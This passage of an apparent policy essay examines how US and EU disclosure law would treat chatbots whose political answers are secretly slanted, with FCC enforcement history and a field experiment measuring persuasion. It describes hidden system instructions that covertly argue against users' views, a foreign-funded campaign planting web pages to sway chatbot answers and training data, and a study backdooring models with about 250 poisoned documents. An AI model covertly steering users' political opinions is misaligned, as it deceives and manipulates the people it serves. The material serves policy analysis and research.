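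The objection is strongest against rules that open a company's internal files. Bailey demanded some of the same records that an investigator of post-training would need, including records of how a company selects material and treats political viewpoints. Lawmakers who want to give a regulator that power could first require a judge's approval and stronger evidence than a chatbot's unfavorable answer about a president.

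Without a disclosure rule, partisan officials could still pursue AI companies over their chatbots' politics, as Bailey did under a consumer law that Missouri already had. Congress could reduce that power by pairing a narrow federal disclosure duty with a limit on deception claims. A company that had published accurate records would not face a deception case merely because an attorney general disliked its chatbot's politics.

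## Who is the sponsor when nobody pays?

If a rule depends on whether somebody paid to change a chatbot's answers, officials don't have to judge the answers themselves. But it also leaves a large gap, because a chatbot's owners have the most control over it and can change it for free.

Suppose a state is voting on Measure 12, which would tax data centres on the electricity they use. Whenever someone asks a popular chatbot about it, the answer discusses lost jobs at length and barely mentions the new money for schools. This slant could arise in five ways, and the user would see the same answer in each case. The committee opposing the measure could pay the chatbot company. The company's owner could order the slant because he thinks such taxes are wrong, or because the company runs data centres in the state. The governor could demand it. Or a lobby could fill the web with articles opposing the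 measure, and the chatbot could find and repeat them without anyone at the company intending it.

None of the three main bodies of law fits this example exactly. Section 317, the broadcasting rule, covers only radio and television stations, so the table shows how it would apply if Congress extended it to chatbots unchanged. Federal election law leaves ballot measures to the states, so in that column the chatbot favours a House candidate who opposes the tax. In the European column, the vote is a referendum in an EU country.

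| Source of the tilt | Section 317, if it covered chatbots | Federal election law | EU Regulation 2024/900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign pays the company | Applies | Arguably applies | Applies |
| The owner believes in the cause | Fails: nobody gives the company anything | Fails: nobody pays a placement fee | Doubtful: the answers may count as editorial content |
| The owner's business would benefit | Fails: nobody gives the company anything | Fails: nobody pays a placement fee | More likely: the motive is evidence of an aim to influence the vote |
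| A government demands it | Doubtful: a threat isn't clearly a payment | Fails: nobody pays a placement fee | Probably applies if the demand comes from a European politician |
| An outsider plants web pages | Doubtful: free political material can count, but the company may not know who supplied it | May cover the pages, but not the answer | May cover the pages, but probably not the answer |

### A campaign pays the company

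Legislators wrote the old rules for cases where someone pays. If Section 317 were extended to chatbots, a company would have to announce a political committee's payment for steering its chatbot's answers, even if the money went to a single engineer. The federal disclaimer rule arguably covers such answers already, and in the EU a company that took money for its answers couldn't defend them as editorial content.

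No campaign is known to have bought a chatbot's answer, but the most widely used chatbot now sells advertising. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence the answers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, each ad appears below the response with the advertiser's name and logo, and people on the Plus, Pro and business plans don't see ads. OpenAI reported in October, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), that ChatGPT was reaching 1.2 billion people a week.

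OpenAI excludes political advertisers for now. Its *Ad policies* list political content among the categories that are "restricted or disallowed", and it tells users on a help page that it keeps all ads out of conversations about politics. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also forbid customers from using its products for mass campaign messages about a candidate, party or ballot measure. These rules apply to advertisers and customers and don't stop OpenAI from slanting its own chatbot.

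OpenAI's advertising rules can also change quickly. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that they had changed four times since March. If OpenAI allowed political advertisements in the same labelled format, existing law would apply to them with little difficulty.

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, was more worried about payments that leave no visible advertisement. Six days after OpenAI's announcement, he wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, warning that an advertiser could pay a developer to train its chatbot more heavily on favourable material, and that users might have no way of knowing (Markey, 2026). He asked OpenAI whether any commercial agreement would influence ChatGPT's training, what it would tell users when a business relationship had affected an answer, and whether it would use people's political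 conversations to choose the advertisements they saw later. But his wording concentrates on products and services, so a company could arguably answer him truthfully without mentioning a payment for political answers.

### The owner acts from conviction

If the owner orders the same tilt because he dislikes taxes on industry, nobody has paid for it, and most of the law no longer applies. Neither Section 317 nor the federal disclaimer rule would require a notice, and the EU regulation would require one only if a regulator could prove that the owner meant to influence the vote. The closest real cases are the two Grok instructions of 2025, though xAI blamed employees for both and neither concerned a vote.

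The owner would also have a defence in the media exemption, which keeps the cost of press coverage from counting as a campaign contribution or expenditure. The FEC and the courts check that no party, committee or candidate controls the outlet, that it is a press entity, and that it was doing a press entity's normal work. The outlet doesn't have to be fair, so a newspaper owner can order the staff to attack a candidate every day until the election and still qualify.

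One can reasonably argue that a chatbot company should be treated like a newspaper. It gathers material from many sources, decides what to include and answers questions about the day's news. Its guidelines on tone and balance resemble a newspaper's style guide. If a newspaper can print its owner's opinion of a candidate without a disclaimer, it seems odd to require one from a chatbot that gives the same opinion in reply to a question. Some newspapers now run their own chatbots, so the FEC would also have trouble separating the press from chatbot companies.

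But most of what a general-purpose chatbot produces is not a news story, commentary or editorial. No editor reads an answer before the user does, and nobody signs it. People generally know what an editorial is, and the other side can read it and respond. The Supreme Court has also refused the exemption to a publisher that departed from its usual work. In *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986), an anti-abortion group claimed that its pre-election "special edition" deserved the same protection as its regular newsletter. The Court disagreed, partly because different staff had prepared the edition and the group had sent it to a far larger audience. A company that sells an impartial assistant and secretly rewrites its instructions a month before a vote has arguably departed from its usual work in a similar way.

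The newspaper comparison is convincing for an openly conservative chatbot or an endorsement on a company's blog. It is much weaker for an assistant whose users don't know they are reading the owner's opinion. But losing the exemption wouldn't create a duty to disclose, because the disclaimer rule would still apply only if someone paid a fee. The exemption matters more if the company has been working with a campaign.

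### The owner's business would benefit

Suppose the owner has no strong views about taxes, but Measure 12 would cost the company $40 million a year. Many users would consider this financial interest more important than the owner's political views. American disclosure rules treat the two motives alike, because the tax saving would come from the result of the vote rather than from a sponsor. The FCC's abandoned 1961 proposal on stations' own financial interests would have come closer to covering this case.

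In the EU, the money at stake would help a regulator show that a company meant to influence the vote. A company facing a $40 million tax bill would struggle to give another reason for slanting its chatbot's answers about the tax.

Companies have used their own products in ballot campaigns. In 2020 Uber sent its California drivers messages through their app in support of Proposition 22, which let the company keep treating them as contractors. The drivers could at least see that Uber was campaigning, and some of them sued. A chatbot company could put the same arguments into ordinary answers, though there is no known case of one doing so. Anthropic's instruction on export controls also involves the company's own interests, but it is public.

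### The owner works with a campaign

If the owner discusses a chatbot's political tilt with a candidate's staff, the free help may count as a donation. Federal law treats free goods and services as in-kind contributions, and it forbids corporations to contribute to federal candidates' campaigns. A company that agreed to favour a House candidate could therefore be in more trouble than one that had only left off a disclaimer.

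Proving it would still be hard. The FEC's test for a coordinated communication covers who paid, what the message contains and how the campaign was involved. For online material, the content part generally requires a placement or promotion fee, which a company doesn't pay to use its own chatbot. A complainant could instead argue that the tilt was a valuable service to the campaign, but would have to put a price on something no company openly sells. Lin suggests that Canadian officials value a party's chatbot by what an equivalent system would cost. An American regulator might start with what advertisers pay to reach the same users.

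Two FEC decisions from 2021 suggest which facts would matter. The publisher of the *National Enquirer* paid a $187,500 penalty for working with Donald Trump's 2016 campaign to buy a woman's story of an affair with him so that nobody would print it. The media exemption didn't protect the publisher, because suppressing a story for a candidate was not normal press work. In the other case, Republicans complained that Twitter had helped Joe Biden by blocking links to a *New York Post* article about his son. The FEC accepted that Twitter had acted for commercial reasons and dismissed the complaint.

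A chatbot company with a secret agreement would resemble the *Enquirer*, while one that acted alone and could point to a business reason would have a defence similar to Twitter's. But Twitter's reason was a content policy, which is easier to defend than wanting a candidate to win because he would cut the company's taxes.

State law would decide the matter for Measure 12 itself. Committees for and against ballot measures can generally accept corporate help, so the main issue would be whether they had to report it.

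### A government demands it

A governor who opposes Measure 12 might hint that the company's next building permit depends on how its chatbot describes the tax. A permit is valuable, but Section 317 concerns things that somebody pays or gives to a station, and a promise not to punish the company doesn't fit that description well. The rule would fit much better if the governor offered a state contract in exchange for a slanted description. Federal election law would help even less against a demand from Washington, because its definition of a "person" excludes the federal government.

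The EU regulation has fewer gaps here. Its list of political actors includes members of national, regional and local governments, so a message published on a minister's behalf could count as political advertising even if nobody paid for it. The exception for official information doesn't apply if the message is designed to influence a vote. Demands from outside Europe are harder to regulate. Erikson points out that many popular chatbots belong to American companies, so the US government could interfere in foreign elections through orders or legislation. American officials aren't on the EU's list, so a regulator would have to rely on the broader test of whether somebody designed the message to influence the result.

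The Missouri attorney general's letters about how chatbots ranked Trump are the closest American example, although they demanded documents rather than a particular answer. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go much further by requiring services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot with many foreign users, has refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The Chinese government published its rules, but a user in Ohio may never have heard of them.

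### An outsider plants web pages

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence a chatbot that searches the web. Much of this is ordinary campaigning. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a republished New York Times report from July, describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's legislature. When someone asked a chatbot whom to support in the primary, it recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd added questions and answers about himself to his campaign website, the chatbot favoured him.

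Lloyd was following advice from CampSight, a tool that the progressive group Run for Something launched in June. It checks how chatbots describe a candidate and suggests changes, which for Lloyd included posting on Reddit. Jordan Haines, the group's chief technology officer, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control, more control than they realize". But Haines has a tool to promote. One changed recommendation could also be partly luck, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told the Times that the models' unpredictability makes the process "really difficult to control".

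There is less doubt about how quickly an edit can reach a chatbot. Caucus AI, a company that researches how chatbots describe politicians, found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes. A false edit could therefore reach voters before another editor removed it.

Federal disclaimer rules require a congressional candidate's website to state who paid for it, but a free post on Reddit generally needs no disclaimer. The rules don't require a chatbot company to tell users when an answer came from the candidate's own publicity.

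The largest documented effort to influence chatbots this way comes from a foreign government. On 18 September 2025, Clock Tower X, a firm run by Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered with the US Justice Department as an agent of Israel. Its first contract came through the advertising company Havas and was worth $6 million, according to Sludge's *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025). Responsible Statecraft reported that the firm was to create "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", meaning web pages intended to change how chatbots discussed Israel.

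The contract grew quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* described a later agreement for $6 million plus a $3 million advertising budget. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed a schedule of seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) gives a total of $46.5 million. That total covers other media work too, so it doesn't show how much Israel spent on chatbots.

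The firm disclosed all this because the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people doing political work for foreign governments to register, file their materials and label them. The U.S. Department of Justice lists more than 35 filings of such material from Clock Tower X between late May and early August 2026. An earlier filing contains a page from the firm's website Allyvia, with a notice that Clock Tower X distributed it on behalf of the State of Israel. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that the filings proved his commitment to transparency. But the filings don't always make the purpose clear. The June filing describes a campaign against antisemitism and lists the payments only as "Digital Advertising".

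A second operation used a website that looked like a research institute's. *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) reports that the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy" published 124 unsigned papers in nine days in August 2026. Nearly all had titles that were questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as whether Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. Piro, a New York media company, ran the operation for Israel through Havas. 404 Media found an invoice for $900,000 to develop the project (*Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*). Piro had registered too, and every page had a foreign-agent notice at the bottom.

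It is unclear how well these efforts worked. Parscale's team claimed success but gave Axios no data, and in March the Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite his sites. By July, Drop Site News had found that Perplexity, an AI search service, did cite one. When asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network. These citations show that the pages can reach users, but Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without them.

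Pages can also affect what future models learn in training. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* reports that seven Clock Tower X sites appeared 294 times in the July index of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that AI developers use. That is a tiny share of its billions of pages. Drop Site News cites an Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a model. But the models in that study learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much easier to isolate than a change in their political views.

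The label on the original page often doesn't reach the user. When Drop Site News asked five chatbots about another of Parscale's sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Copilot left it out. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute foreign-policy think tank, says that when he brought up the foreign-agent notice on Hanover's pages, Perplexity replied that users could visit the website and judge its trustworthiness themselves. If a model learned the material in training, there may be no link to follow.

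The FCC faced a similar question when stations aired free films about the Kohler strike. By its reasoning, a chatbot company that repeats free propaganda should name the supplier, even if the material arrived indirectly. The comparison is weaker if the company doesn't know the source, because stations only have to make reasonable enquiries. But the company has much less excuse for not knowing if the source page carries a foreign-agent notice.

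### What would have to change

Paid political steering needs the least new law. Congress would have to add chatbots to the sponsorship rule and state clearly that a paid change to an answer counts as political advertising. States would have to do the same for ballot measures. The EU's definition of political advertising already appears broad enough to cover paid changes.

Amendments could cover steering that serves the owner's business, as well as planted pages and some government demands. Lawmakers could revive the FCC's 1961 proposal and require a company to disclose its financial stake when it steers answers about a vote. They could require chatbots to repeat any sponsor notice that appears on a page they cite, which would make FARA labels much more useful. But a domestic lobby that used the same methods as Clock Tower X would often have no duty to label its material, so domestic lobbies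 would need their own labelling rule. The law could also require companies to publish government requests to change political answers, much as Google already reports government requests to remove content. Publication would have to be automatic, because a government has little reason to enforce such a duty against itself.

When a company steers its chatbot out of political conviction, a different kind of rule is needed, because there is no sponsor to disclose and amending the advertising law wouldn't change that. Deception law could apply if the company had promised impartial answers. Otherwise, a duty to disclose would have to depend on the secret instruction itself, or on the guidelines used to score the model's answers if the company steered it in training.

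Requiring disclosure of the instruction in every case would also make the owner's motive less important, because investigators would need to establish it only when the notice also had to name a sponsor. Motive is hard to establish, since an owner of data centres can always claim to have opposed such taxes on principle, and a company that has given in to a governor can say it changed its mind. Planted pages would still need separate treatment, because in those cases the company has given no instruction that it could disclose.

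## How well existing disclosure laws have been enforced

However Congress defined the sponsor of a chatbot's answers, someone would still have to catch the companies that didn't disclose it. Regulators have caught hidden sponsors before, but usually years later and often because an outsider brought them the evidence. The FCC has the longest enforcement record.

### Armstrong Williams and the Education Department

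In 2004 the conservative commentator Armstrong Williams promoted No Child Left Behind (NCLB), President George W. Bush's education law, on television without telling viewers that the Department of Education was paying him. The $240,000 deal ran through the public relations firm Ketchum. PR Watch's *Time To Pay for Payola Pundit Armstrong Williams* quotes the contract, under which Williams was to "regularly comment on NCLB during the course of his broadcasts". He was also to encourage the producers of another programme, *America's Black Forum*, to cover the law.

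*USA Today* uncovered the contract through freedom-of-information requests, according to Reason's *Seriously, When Do I Get My $240,000?*, and in January 2005 Free Press and several thousand people complained to the FCC. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2007), its staff then demanded documents from Williams's company and Ketchum, and also received more than 100 hours of recorded programmes. They picked out the episodes that discussed the law without naming a sponsor, then wrote to the stations that might have aired them. Williams's company said the department had paid only for advertisements, but the contract and Williams's own monthly reports contradicted this.

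In October 2007 the FCC proposed two fines at its standard rate of $4,000 per violation. Sonshine, which owned a station in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, faced $40,000 for showing five episodes of Williams's programme twice each. Williams's company had paid it $100 per showing. Sonshine suggested this was too little to count, but the FCC replied that the law covers "any money". Sinclair, a much larger station owner, faced $36,000 because nine of its stations had shown an episode of *America's Black Forum* called "2004 Election Countdown". Nobody had paid Sinclair, but it had accepted a free political programme without saying who supplied it. The FCC had to decide that the episode was political, which was easy because it included clips from the party conventions, but it didn't have to decide whether Williams was right about schools.

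Two years later, the FCC cut Sonshine's fine to $32,000 because the station had no other violations on its record, according to Eggerton's *No Fine Left Behind*. Sonshine paid the reduced fine. Next TV's *FCC Fines Stations Over Armstrong* reported that Sinclair said it would go to court rather than pay.

The FCC did not fine Williams himself, although his deal was worth $240,000 and it took $32,000 from a station that had earned $1,000. It found that he had broken the law by not telling the stations about the government's money, but it only issued a citation, with a warning that further violations could cost up to $11,000 per day or per incident. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had already concluded that the Education Department broke the law against "covert propaganda" (Davis, 2005, *GAO: Education Dept.’s PR Deal With Armstrong Williams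 Violated Law*).

The fines also had little to do with the hidden government money that had caused the outrage. Sonshine and Sinclair both said they knew nothing about that money, and the FCC penalised them for failing to identify Williams or his company as the supplier. If they had complied, viewers of *The Right Side with Armstrong Williams* would have learned that Williams's company was behind it, but not that the Department of Education was involved. The *Joint Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein and Commissioner Michael J. Copps* said that everyone in the chain of production has a duty to report the real source, and called the FCC's action "overdue". But the FCC fined only the companies at the end of that chain. A chatbot law enforced the same way would fine the company that displays the answer and only warn the lobby that hid the payment.

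### Corporate videos in the news

A video news release is a ready-made report that a company gives to newsrooms, hoping they will air it as their own journalism. In 2006, Free Press and the Center for Media and Democracy, which tracked these videos, complained to the FCC about stations that had aired them as their own reporting.

In September 2007, the FCC proposed its first fines for airing video news releases without identifying their sponsors, against Comcast's regional cable channel CN8. It proposed $4,000 for one video on 21 September, and $16,000 for four more five days later. Comcast argued that the agency had no authority over a cable company's use of these videos. Next TV's *FCC Hits CN8 Over Video News Releases* reported that the FCC disagreed. The FCC already had a sponsorship rule written for cable, but it has none for chatbots, so a chatbot company would presumably make the same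 argument with much more success.

Some broadcast stations waited far longer for a decision. In October 2006 WMGM, a New Jersey station, ran a health report on treating colds, supplied by the makers of the cold remedy Zicam. The report showed the product about four times, and a doctor recommended it by name. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2011), the station announced that a local hospital had sponsored the segment, but the hospital had nothing to do with the video. The FCC thought this might have confused viewers more than no announcement. Its staff questioned the station in April 2007 and had a full reply, with a recording, by June, but they didn't propose a fine until March 2011, when they set it at $4,000.

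The FCC proposed a $4,000 fine against KMSP, a Minnesota station owned by Fox, over a summer story about convertibles that used General Motors footage without a sponsorship disclosure. Fox said nobody had received anything for showing the footage and compared it to a press release. The FCC decided that the story featured General Motors cars far more than its subject required, so the exemption for free material didn't apply, and it confirmed the fine in July 2011, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *FCC Confirms $4000 Fine for Televising Video News Release Without Sponsorship ID* (2011).

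The FCC acted on few of these complaints. MPR News' *FCC hits KMSP with $4K fine over video news release* (2011) reported that the groups had complained about KMSP and 137 other stations, and that by Free Press's count the FCC had acted on seven complaints. If each station counts as one complaint, that is about one in twenty, almost five years after the broadcasts. The Zicam case suggests that missing evidence wasn't the main reason for the slow response. The complainants had named the station, the product and its maker, and the station admitted airing the video, but the FCC still took nearly four years to act on the station's reply.

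### Sinclair's sponsored cancer stories

The largest sponsorship case began in April 2016 with an anonymous complaint alleging that a cancer charity, the Huntsman Cancer Foundation, was paying for favourable coverage on Sinclair's stations. The FCC found that Sinclair had agreed to accept payment for material ranging from news stories of about a minute to full-length programmes, and that its stations had not clearly told viewers the material was sponsored. Sinclair had also passed the material to 13 stations owned by others without mentioning the sponsor, so those stations couldn't tell their viewers, according to CommLawBlog's *A Proposed Fine of $13.4M for Undisclosed Sponsored Content*.

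In December 2017 the FCC proposed fining Sinclair $13,376,200. At the standard $4,000 each, the 1,723 apparent violations came to $6,892,000. The agency nearly doubled this because of the gravity of the case and Sinclair's previous violations of other rules (Next TV's *FCC Proposes $13M Sinclair Fine Over Paid Programming*). Sinclair (2017) blamed "simple human error" and said no viewer had suffered harm. The FCC's two Democrats thought the fine much too small and wanted over $82 million, according to Davis+Gilbert's *FCC Proposes Fine Against Sinclair*. The proposed fine was indeed small for Sinclair, amounting to less than two days' revenue for a company that had taken in more than $2.7 billion the previous year.

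Sinclair settled with the FCC in May 2020 for $48 million, which Los Angeles Times' *FCC slaps Sinclair Broadcast with a record $48-million fine for ‘unacceptable’ conduct* (2020) called the largest financial penalty in the agency's history. The settlement covered hidden sponsorship, but it also ended investigations into Sinclair's failed merger with Tribune, another broadcaster, and its negotiations with pay-television companies. Multichannel News' *FCC Releases $48 Million Sinclair Consent Decree* attributes $13 million to the sponsorship violations, roughly the amount the FCC first proposed. Sinclair admitted those violations and accepted a four-year compliance plan, according to the FCC's *Commission Adopts Order and Enters into Consent Decree with Sinclair Broadcast Group*.

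The case shows that the FCC can impose a serious penalty when it counts every broadcast. But it concerned cancer treatment, not politics, and nobody needed a decision before an election. The table shows how long the agency took just to propose a fine.

| Case | Complaint | Proposed fine | Time between them | Amount proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams's commentary | January 2005 | October 2007 | 2 years 9 months | $76,000 |
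| Zicam video on WMGM | November 2006 | March 2011 | 4 years 4 months | $4,000 |
| Sinclair's cancer stories | April 2016 | December 2017 | 1 year 8 months | $13,376,200 |

Sinclair's stations showed "2004 Election Countdown" in September 2004, but the FCC didn't propose a penalty until Bush was most of the way through his second term. By contrast, users exposed Grok's South Africa instruction within hours. Even an agency much faster than the FCC would probably act on a hidden slant only after the vote it was meant to influence, so a chatbot rule would have to work mainly by deterring companies.

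### The foreign-sponsor rule

The FCC's most ambitious recent disclosure effort concerned programmes from foreign governments. In the late 2010s, reporters found Russian and Chinese state programmes on American stations whose audiences didn't know the source. The rules at the time required stations to name the sponsor but not the sponsor's link to a foreign country (Henderson, 2025, *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission*). In April 2021 the FCC ordered stations to announce that link whenever a foreign government or its agent provided a programme on leased airtime.

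An FCC rule required stations to ask anyone leasing airtime whether they were acting for a foreign government, then check the answer by searching two federal sources, including the Justice Department's website of registered foreign agents. Broadcasters sued before the FCC had punished anyone under the rule. In July 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the search requirement but kept the rest of the rule. The court held that the law, which requires stations to get information from their employees and the people they deal with directly, creates "a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation", as quoted in the FCC's *Sponsorship Identification Requirements for Foreign Government-Provided Programming* (2022).

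The FCC's replacement rule, adopted in 2024, lets a station either exchange written certifications with its customer or ask the customer to search for its own name in the two sources and send a screenshot. The station meets its obligation once it asks, even if the customer lies or never replies. The new version also covered political issue advertisements, and the same appeals court upheld it in August 2025.

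Stations have nonetheless been slow to feel its full effect, because the FCC has kept delaying the stricter checks. It moved the compliance deadline from December 2025 to June 2026. Then in May 2026 it let the checks start for leased programmes but suspended them for issue advertisements for up to two more years, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Further Delays* (2026). A station that actually knows a foreign government is behind an issue advertisement must still say so. The agency said its record contained no evidence of foreign governments sponsoring such advertisements. It is reasonable to weigh that against the burden of the checks, but the reasoning is a bit circular, since the checks are one way of finding such evidence.

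The 2022 ruling matters more for chatbots than the delays do. Clock Tower X, the firm that Israel paid to influence chatbots' answers, appears in the Justice Department's register, which a chatbot company could search automatically whenever its chatbot cited a new website. Under the wording of the broadcasting law, the FCC couldn't make even a television station run that search. If Congress copied that wording into a chatbot law, a company could meet its duty by asking the people it deals with, and it doesn't deal with Clock Tower X. But because the court was interpreting a statute, Congress can word a chatbot law differently.

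### The Federal Election Commission

The FEC's record on hidden online sponsors is weaker, partly because the agency chose for years not to regulate them. After Congress rewrote campaign-finance law in 2002, the FEC exempted the whole internet from its definition of public advertising. A federal judge rejected the exemption in 2004, but the FEC's 2006 replacement rule covered only messages that somebody paid to place on another person's website.

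Even those messages could avoid a disclaimer. In 2011 Facebook asked the FEC to confirm that its advertisements were too small to need one. The FEC has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most decisions need four votes. No answer received four votes, so Facebook and its advertisers carried on without guidance. The agency began work on new disclaimer rules for the internet that same year and finished in December 2022.

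In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, had spent around $100,000 on some 3,000 advertisements between June 2015 and May 2017. Facebook already had the payment records, and some of the payments were in roubles, but it found the pattern only when it searched after the 2016 election. In February 2018 federal prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies, including the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg operation behind the accounts, but the Russians never stood trial.

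A better disclaimer rule would have caught fewer of these advertisements than people often assume. By Facebook's account, most mentioned neither the election nor a candidate. They were about race, guns, immigration and similar subjects, which the disclaimer rule generally doesn't cover unless a political committee is advertising. The law already bars foreigners from spending money on American elections, and those willing to break it are unlikely to add an honest "paid for by" line.

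The 2022 rule took effect in March 2023, but it did little about influencers, people with large online followings. A campaign that pays an influencer for favourable posts must report the expense, but federal election rules don't generally require the influencer to tell followers about the payment. A company that took money to change its own chatbot's answers could use this as a precedent, claiming that it resembles a paid influencer more than a website selling ad space. A private answer is not much like a social media post, but the members of a divided commission might not agree on that either.

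The commission needs four members for a quorum, and without one it cannot open an investigation, approve a penalty or issue guidance. It lacked a quorum for most of the 2020 election campaign. It lost its quorum again at the end of April 2025, after two departures and President Trump's removal of a Democratic commissioner, and still had none at the end of that year. The commission could act on a complaint about a chatbot only if the president had nominated, and the Senate had confirmed, enough members for a quorum.

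The FEC sometimes succeeds. It obtained $187,500 from the *National Enquirer*'s publisher after the company had admitted the payment to federal prosecutors, who had powers and evidence that the FEC rarely has at the start of a case. State enforcement can also be tougher. For example, a Washington State court penalised Meta over its political advertising records.

### Europe's first year

The EU's political advertising regulation has stronger penalties than either American system. National authorities can fine a company up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. But the largest platforms left the market before the rules applied. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop that October. Both complained that the rules were unclear or unworkable.

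Whether this is a success depends on what one wanted from the law. If a company bans political advertisements and applies the ban properly, nobody can buy a secretly sponsored one from it. But voters lose the labels and archive entries that the regulation was meant to create, and campaigners can still reach people through ordinary posts, where there may be no payment to trace. OpenAI's current ban on political advertisers has a similar effect.

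The regulation is too new to judge by its penalties. It took full effect on 10 October 2025. If a complaint filed that day moved at the pace of the FCC's Sinclair case, it would lead to a proposed fine in the summer of 2027.

### What a chatbot case would have

In the FCC's successful cases, investigators had a record of who paid for or supplied the material, a station that had to answer their letters, and a broadcast that outsiders could watch.

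A chatbot case would usually have an equivalent of the station, because the company whose name is on the app is easy to find, even if it uses another company's model. But the FCC has extra power over stations because they need licences, and chatbot companies have no comparable licence. Sinclair's settlement cleared the way for the agency to consider renewing its licences, which may have been worth more to the company than $48 million.

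A paid slant would also leave a contract or an invoice, but somebody would have to know to ask for it. Thousands of people watched Armstrong Williams praise the education law and couldn't tell that the government had paid him. A newspaper found out by requesting the contract, which it could do only because a public agency had signed it. An anonymous complainant told the FCC about Huntsman's payments. In both cases the broadcasts helped the FCC prove and count the violations after somebody else had exposed the payments. The corporate videos are the main exception, since a watchdog group could recognise the footage. A private contract between a lobby and a chatbot company could not be obtained through freedom-of-information requests, so regulators would depend on employees who came forward or on a rule requiring companies to file such contracts in advance.

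Outsiders would find it much harder to see what the chatbot had said. A user can save a slanted answer but can't show what other people received. Audits can show some of this, but only for the questions the auditors think to ask. The company's logs could show more, if the law required the company to keep them. When Sonshine couldn't produce its records of the Williams broadcasts, the FCC used recordings that Williams's company had handed over. A private chatbot answer may have no copy outside the company except on the user's screen.

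Grok's case was unusual because the chatbot gave many of its answers publicly, on X. An investigator in May 2025 could have identified the company and read many of the answers, but there was no known payment. If another company slanted its model through post-training and the answers were private, an investigator would start with little more than the company's name. Planted web pages are easier to pursue, at least when the firm behind them has to register, as Clock Tower X did.

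Lawmakers would also need to rethink penalties. The FCC's $4,000 rate worked against Sinclair because each broadcast was a separate violation. For a hidden instruction that slants a million answers, the same rate produces a fine of $4 billion if each answer counts as a violation and $4,000 if only the instruction counts. Neither amount is sensible, so lawmakers could instead fine the company for each day an undisclosed instruction was in use, which a dated prompt history would show, and set the daily amount as a share of the company's revenue.

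## How far hidden steering moves political opinions

The size of any penalty, and arguably the case for having a disclosure rule at all, should depend on how much hidden steering changes people's views. Many experiments show that a chatbot can move political opinions in a single conversation. In nearly all of them, though, the researchers arranged that conversation, whereas a company would have to steer people who mostly want help with everyday tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets.

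### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez and colleagues designed their 2026 field experiment around that difficulty. They emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to try a new chatbot, which ran on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Like commercial chatbots, it could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants small amounts for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get them used to the product. Participants' average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

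In August the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to one of two versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, 1,422 used a version with a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers had randomly picked 632 of those 1,738 to have one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey, which 514 of them took. Everyone else who took the survey chatted about autumn instead.

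The researchers chose UBI because it should be an easy subject for hidden persuasion. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs, money and AI.

The table shows how far each approach moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers use it to compare studies that asked different questions. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 SD moves someone from the middle past about 1 percent of other people, and a shift of 0.36 SD moves them past about 14 percent.

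| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-question index of views on UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for a UBI of $1,500 a month, as if in a ballot | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95 percent interval for the ballot figure | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Given the interval for hidden steering, the true effect on the imaginary ballot could plausibly be anywhere from a small shift against the intended direction to a shift of almost 4 points toward it. The 0.034 figure is more precise because it draws on three questions, but it is only just distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant based on a test for movement in the intended direction only, which they chose in advance. They detected no movement at any stage in their weekly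 surveys, which included one of the three questions.

### Why so little persuasion got through

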